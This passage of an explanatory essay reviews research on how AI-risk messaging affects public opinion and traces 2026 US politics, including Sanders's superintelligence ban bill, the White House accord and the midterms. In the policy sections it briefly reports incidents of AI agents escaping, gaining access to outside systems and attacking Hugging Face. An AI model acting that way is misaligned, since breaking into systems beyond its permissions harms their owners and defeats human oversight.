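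The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May. It looked convincing before the adjustment, but Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects existed, three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. After the adjustment, the fall narrowly missed that threshold. It did not reappear in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one from each category.

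The June experiment could have missed a small effect. The rise of 0.11 points has a margin of error of about 0.3, based on the published figures, so extinction headlines could have lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. A much larger fall is unlikely.

People who had just read about extinction still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

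The experiments have some weaknesses. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender but did not draw them at random from the population. Because the control group read nothing, part of the effect may come from reading any worrying news about AI. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

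Rating scales also don't capture the scarcity of attention that the argument depends on. Participants can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, even though a newspaper can lead its front page with only one of them.

### Journalists, funders and lawmakers

Crawford and Calo worried about researchers' attention, and much of the later criticism concerns governments and funders. An experiment on readers cannot settle what happens in these institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

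Counting articles would be a start, but the result depends on whether one measures the number of articles on a topic or their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI's present harms one year and none on extinction. The next year, as interest in AI surges, it publishes 150 on present harms and 50 on extinction. The share devoted to present harms has fallen from 100 to 75 per cent, which a critic could call distraction, but their number has risen by half. Whether the extinction articles took space from other AI stories or from sport depends on what the editors would have printed otherwise.

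It is also unclear whether funding for existential risk came at the expense of work on present harms. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This took a great deal of money from work on present harms if the donors would otherwise have funded research on biased algorithms, but none if they would have given it to malaria charities. Grant records and interviews with donors could help show which is closer to the truth. To study lawmakers' attention, researchers could compare the hearings and amendments devoted to each kind of harm.

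### A test of campaign messages

People who fear extinction from AI want to know whether to mention it at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises against leading with it. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

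The team used maximum difference scaling to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Forcing people to choose has an advantage over asking for ratings, since many respondents would rate every message highly.

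But the scores show only which messages people prefer to others. If 50 per cent of people would sign a petition about jobs and 45 per cent would sign one about extinction, extinction could still rank last despite being nearly as useful to a campaign. The ranking could be the same if 5 per cent would sign the jobs petition and nobody would sign the extinction one. Without a control group, the test also cannot show whether any message made people more willing to act.

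Respondents also didn't have to act, for example by signing a petition. They only predicted what would move them, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. The team's focus groups raise doubts about the winning theme in particular. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their positions.

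Three messages are also a small sample of what campaigners could say on a subject. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the result for the whole theme. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. A different message about extinction might also have done better.

A message may also be popular because people already agree with it. Respondents may have chosen the message about jobs because they were already worried about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi measured how much reading headlines changed people's answers, and the headlines about extinction did change some. At the Harvard talk, people new to the arguments about extinction changed their views more than people who knew them well. Campaigners who want to persuade people therefore need a different test from those who want to recruit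 people who already agree.

The Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk, produced the test with the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But Seismic had reported strong public concern about jobs and relationships earlier in 2025, and the new results supported a strategy based on those subjects. The paper appeared as a preprint, before any journal had reviewed it.

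They suggest that messages about extinction do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The evidence about reminders of death is disputed even outside the context of AI, since a large multi-lab project failed to reproduce one of the classic results.

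Their strategy also works only if anger about chatbots and children leads to laws that guard against catastrophes too, such as requirements for independent audits and safety tests before release. They acknowledge that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

Other organisations test messages about AI for different purposes. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a Blue Rose Research report whose last slide gives its aim as finding language that "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank that receives money from technology companies, so it has its own interests. But its criticism is useful because a message can win votes for a party without making anyone more worried about AI.

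### Scientists, company heads and chatbots

Audiences also judge a warning by who gives it, and usually trust people more when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist Elaine Walster and her colleagues attributed opinions about the courts to a convicted criminal. He persuaded few people when he wanted weaker courts but many when he wanted stronger ones.

It is hard to say which of these cases the head of an AI company resembles. An executive who calls his product dangerous seems to be arguing against his own interest, but listeners may dismiss the warning as hype. Jacob Coxon was harder to accuse of hype when he left Anthropic.

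*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) compares views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought the scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. This might make people distrust AI scientists, or it might make their warnings more believable, since the public already suspects that something is going wrong.

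*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) reports an experiment in a representative American survey. It randomly varied what respondents read about AI and who delivered the message, then measured support for regulation. Varying both makes it possible to separate the speaker's effect from the message's. But the messages were about racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models. No published experiment seems to have attributed the same extinction warning to both a scientist and a company head.

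Telling people that scientists agree can change their opinions. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. The experiments draw on the gateway belief model, which researchers developed mainly for climate change. It holds that people who learn that scientists agree will revise their own beliefs, and then their views on policy. The results show that scientists' authority can reassure the public about AI as well as alarm it.

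Scientists disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, and how journalists present this disagreement also matters. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists held each view on several questions. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at distinguishing the questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from those that divided them. A debate between one worried and one unworried AI researcher may similarly suggest an even split, regardless of how many researchers hold each view.

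Chatbots now deliver messages too, and their reputation can affect how well they persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT for three rounds. A warning that the chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive. If politicians convince their supporters that chatbots are partisan, those supporters may also pay less attention to what chatbots say about AI risk.

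### Party leaders

People often support their party's position even when it contradicts their principles. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge a welfare policy. Liberal students supported a strict policy if he told them that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if he told them that Republicans did. Both groups denied that the party's endorsement had influenced them. The political scientist Stephen Nicholson found in 2012 that leaders of the opposing party can influence people more than leaders of their own party. An opposing leader's endorsement turned people against a policy, while an endorsement from their own party's leader did little to win their support.

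For some years, American politicians gave the public few such signals about AI. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on case studies and a survey of legislators, describes broad support from both parties for early AI policy. One reason was that neither party had an established position for its members to follow.

Voters' opinions have since begun to divide by party. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) shows that Green Party supporters in Germany and Democrats in the United States were more likely than others to favour AI moderation, such as measures for safety and against bias. Their parties' leaders take similar positions. Voters may have adopted their leaders' views, but leaders also respond to voters, and people who like regulation may choose parties that agree with them.

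Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez, with two colleagues, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about how they thought AI affected the economy. People who saw it as a threat to workers and consumers tended to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and these beliefs already matched their politics. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that politicians could easily exploit this division. This prediction is reasonable, but the survey did not test what happens when politicians try to exploit the division.

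A party leader's warning could have large effects that cancel out in an average. If Bernie Sanders raised concern about superintelligence by 8 points among Democrats and lowered it by 8 points among an equal number of Republicans, a study that reported only the overall change would show no effect. Scientists may not be able to avoid this problem by staying out of politics. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that Democrats and Republicans already differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

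### Concern, policy and action

A message that frightens people about AI may not change which laws they want, and people who want a law may do nothing to get it. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that the parties differed on regulation despite their equal concern. Someone can fear AI and still oppose a new law because she expects the government to enforce it badly or use it against her.

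*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a statistical model of survey answers to examine how opinions about AI and its regulation are connected. Awareness of AI did not lead directly to support for regulation, which depended largely on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. Campaigners for a law may therefore gain more support by explaining why current rules would fail than by describing the danger again. However, the model shows only which answers go together, so an experiment would be needed to test whether this approach works.

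Getting people to act is harder still. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film about climate change, as evidence that a film can mobilise the public. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that viewers knew more after watching it, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their emissions, but a month later this willingness had not necessarily led to action. People worried about climate change can take steps such as driving less. It is less obvious what someone who fears superintelligence should do, so campaigns may need to make a specific request, such as writing to a legislator about a particular bill.

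Researchers can measure action more directly by recording what people do than by asking what they intend to do. Hoes and Gilardi included petition signing as an outcome, although their article focuses on ratings of risk. A stronger test would be to show people different messages and count the letters that then reach legislators' offices.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measure opinions in the same session as the message, when people still remember it and may guess what the researchers hope to find. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed in 2010 that most people who hear opposing messages days or weeks apart give more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one has faded. Someone who reads about extinction from AI on Monday and an AI-designed cancer treatment on Friday may answer a Saturday poll as though she had read only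 the second article.

The effects of some written arguments last longer. In a study published in 2018, Alexander Coppock and his colleagues had thousands of people read newspaper opinion articles on subjects such as transport and tax. They found that about half of the immediate effect on readers' views remained after ten days, and much of it remained after a month. An opinion article gives reasons that readers can repeat to themselves, so the essays and books in the AGI debate may have more lasting effects than headlines do.

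The effect of a single message may also differ from the effect of years of coverage. Repetition could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, or people could stop noticing the warnings. By 2024, many people in Hoes and Gilardi's control group must already have heard that AI might destroy humanity, so the experiments mostly measured the effect of hearing it again.

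## How public opinion affects laboratories and lawmakers

In September 2026, polls found that most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down and nearly all wanted some kind of guardrails. Congress still left to campaign for the midterms without passing an AI safety bill. On 3 November, the Democrats, many of whom had promised stricter rules, won both chambers.

Public opinion can change policy in two ways. Politicians may change their positions for fear of losing votes, or voters may replace them with people who already hold different views. But politicians in 2026 had other reasons to act on AI, most importantly the break-ins by AI agents that summer. They also had reasons not to act, such as rivalry with China.

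### Sanders, Bannon and Trump

On 15 September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly", a Future of Life Institute forum in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports an audience of nearly 300. The other speakers included members of Congress from both parties, a teachers' union leader and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*.

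The two men agreed on the danger but not the remedy. Sanders wanted a law against superintelligence and a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted Trump to act without Congress and to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. He also accused AI companies of using the crisis to create a "cartel". Supporters of both men might tell a pollster that the government should act, but no single bill would satisfy them all.

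Sanders told the forum that he would introduce his ban the following week. The September polls cannot have prompted that decision, because Politico's interviews ended the day he spoke and the CBS News and Reuters/Ipsos polls had not yet started. Earlier polls may have encouraged him, but he had already spent a year campaigning against what he called "AI oligarchs".

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought companies should police safety themselves. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump went further, telling the United Nations on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also wanted official documents to replace "artificial intelligence", which he thought sounded fake, with "super intelligence".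 If the public adopts this usage, polls about banning superintelligence will become harder to interpret, because some respondents will take the word to mean any chatbot.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and courts could dissolve companies that broke it, a penalty the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

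Sanders's bill defines superintelligence broadly. According to a summary reported in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include much of what other people call AGI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late-September survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette in which 58 per cent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But the survey defined it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, so some of these voters might not support a ban as broad as Sanders's.

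Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gained access to outside systems. Ten House members from both parties had also cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September focused partly on the attack on Hugging Face, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

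The incidents also let lawmakers act without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted to discuss how to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then announced a bill that would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents if they failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

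The incidents therefore probably influenced the content of these bills more than the polls did. But politicians seldom admit to following polls, so their stated reasons may understate the influence of opinion. The incidents also alarmed voters, which may have made the bills more attractive to sponsor.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after his United Nations speech, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, to have an internal team check that the controls worked, and to accept outside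 audits and oversight by their boards.

Binding rules made no progress that day. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had also stalled.

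Some evidence suggests that public opinion contributed to the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed at the signing that people needed to be confident that the technology worked as intended. But the accord also suited the companies commercially. Companies spend less on keeping a voluntary promise than on complying with a law, and a company that already employs auditors can argue that a law is unnecessary. The summer's break-ins had given the companies a further reason to improve their controls. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's description of the pledge as "morally binding" because companies could stop considering themselves bound by it.

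White House officials met the companies on 3 December, after the election, and set deadlines for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. This follow-up is some evidence that the accord was more than a campaign gesture, but the Democrats' victory had also given the companies a new reason to show that self-policing worked.

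### Data centres

Opinion had a clearer effect on how politicians dealt with data centres. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, had supported data centres and faced a close election. In August his party's Senate campaign organisation warned in a memo that the issue was the "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. By September he was leading the Senate effort to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to stop data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills. The memo shows that his party thought the issue was costing him votes, so fear of voters is a more convincing explanation for his support for the bill than for the accord.

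The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3, but the bill only required state regulators to consider making companies pay. Senate Democrats called it optional and blocked it on 30 September, when 57 senators voted to advance it, three fewer than needed. Democrats may have wanted a stronger law, but they also had an interest in denying Republicans a success five weeks before the election. Public anger had made both parties want to act without letting the other take the credit.

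Voters in dozens of cities passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The effect of public opinion is clear in these cases because voters made the decisions themselves, without needing approval from Congress or Trump. But votes on data centres are poor evidence of what people believe about superintelligence.

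It is harder to tell how much public opinion influenced state legislation. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though a technology trade group had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). His decision shows that industry lobbying can fail, but not that he was responding to pressure from voters.

### Why broad concern may have little effect

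A lawmaker needs to know how many people would change their vote over an issue, as well as how many agree with a policy. Suppose 600 of a senator's 1,000 voters support an AI safety law. If she would lose 10 of their votes by blocking it, but would lose 30 votes to hostile advertisements by supporting it, blocking the law is safer for her even though most of her voters want it. In the early summer of 2026, only 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, so this calculation may have been realistic for many senators.

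The rules of Congress also favour opponents of a bill. It must pass both chambers, it usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and the president can veto it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than supporters can pass one. A company content with the existing law therefore needs far fewer allies than campaigners who want to change it.

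AI companies and investors funded campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least 54 million dollars to support light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic and Dario Amodei helped fund, spent more than 63 million dollars to support stricter rules. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates and 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its support.

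Their best-known contest was a June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, so the result does not prove that money decided the race. His defeat may still have worried other lawmakers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" them into keeping quiet about AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Such an effect would be difficult to measure because there is no voting record for bills that lawmakers decide not to propose.

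Campaign spending did not always win a candidate's agreement. Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash from voters in both parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election. The backlash may not be the only reason, since *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reported that Leading the Future thought money was more effective in primaries.

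Opponents of regulation can also keep fighting a law after it passes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that the privacy group EPIC said lacked many important safety requirements. Lawmakers who weaken a law at this stage probably have less to fear from voters, few of whom follow lawsuits and amendments closely.

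### What the election changed

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger over data centres had helped the Democrats win. Husted lost in Ohio to Sherrod Brown, who had campaigned on the issue. But many of the voters who cited AI would have chosen the same party anyway, and they also had other grievances. In an AP-NORC poll at the start of October, only 17 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living.

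The defeats of industry-backed candidates are equally hard to interpret. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side supported by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Many of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won even in Texas and South Carolina. To find out whether AI itself lost them votes, researchers would have to compare them with similar Republicans without ties to the industry.

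The election, whatever decided it, changed who could write the laws. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, would have stopped states from placing certain new duties on AI developers. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that this version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The worry about such systems comes directly from the AGI debate. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. People who voted Democratic because of food prices may therefore have helped to strengthen an AI bill without knowing it existed.

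The new majorities will not be large enough to pass such a bill alone. With 56 senators, the Democrats need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House. Incoming Democratic committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over some of their work.

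Congress agreed more easily on measures aimed at China. After a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia in November, the leaders of both parties in the House supported using the annual defence bill to add limits on chip exports. Competition with China, which Johnson had given as a reason not to regulate AI companies, was also a reason to restrict what they could sell.

### Effects inside the laboratories

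There is no good evidence from autumn 2026 that public disapproval changed whom the laboratories recruited, who stayed or what they studied. In the closest case, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another 25 million dollars after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. That shows employees can change an executive's political spending, but they may have objected because of their own views on AI safety rather than because the public disapproved of their employer.

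Resignations do not settle the question either. Jacob Coxon said he left Anthropic because of the danger he saw in the technology, so his departure tells us little about how a company's unpopularity affects its staff. Disapproval might discourage some applicants and attract others who hope to make AI safer from the inside. Companies know how many people refuse their job offers, but have little reason to publish the figures. They might also respond to a bad reputation by paying more, which could let them fill their posts as before, so outsiders would see no change.
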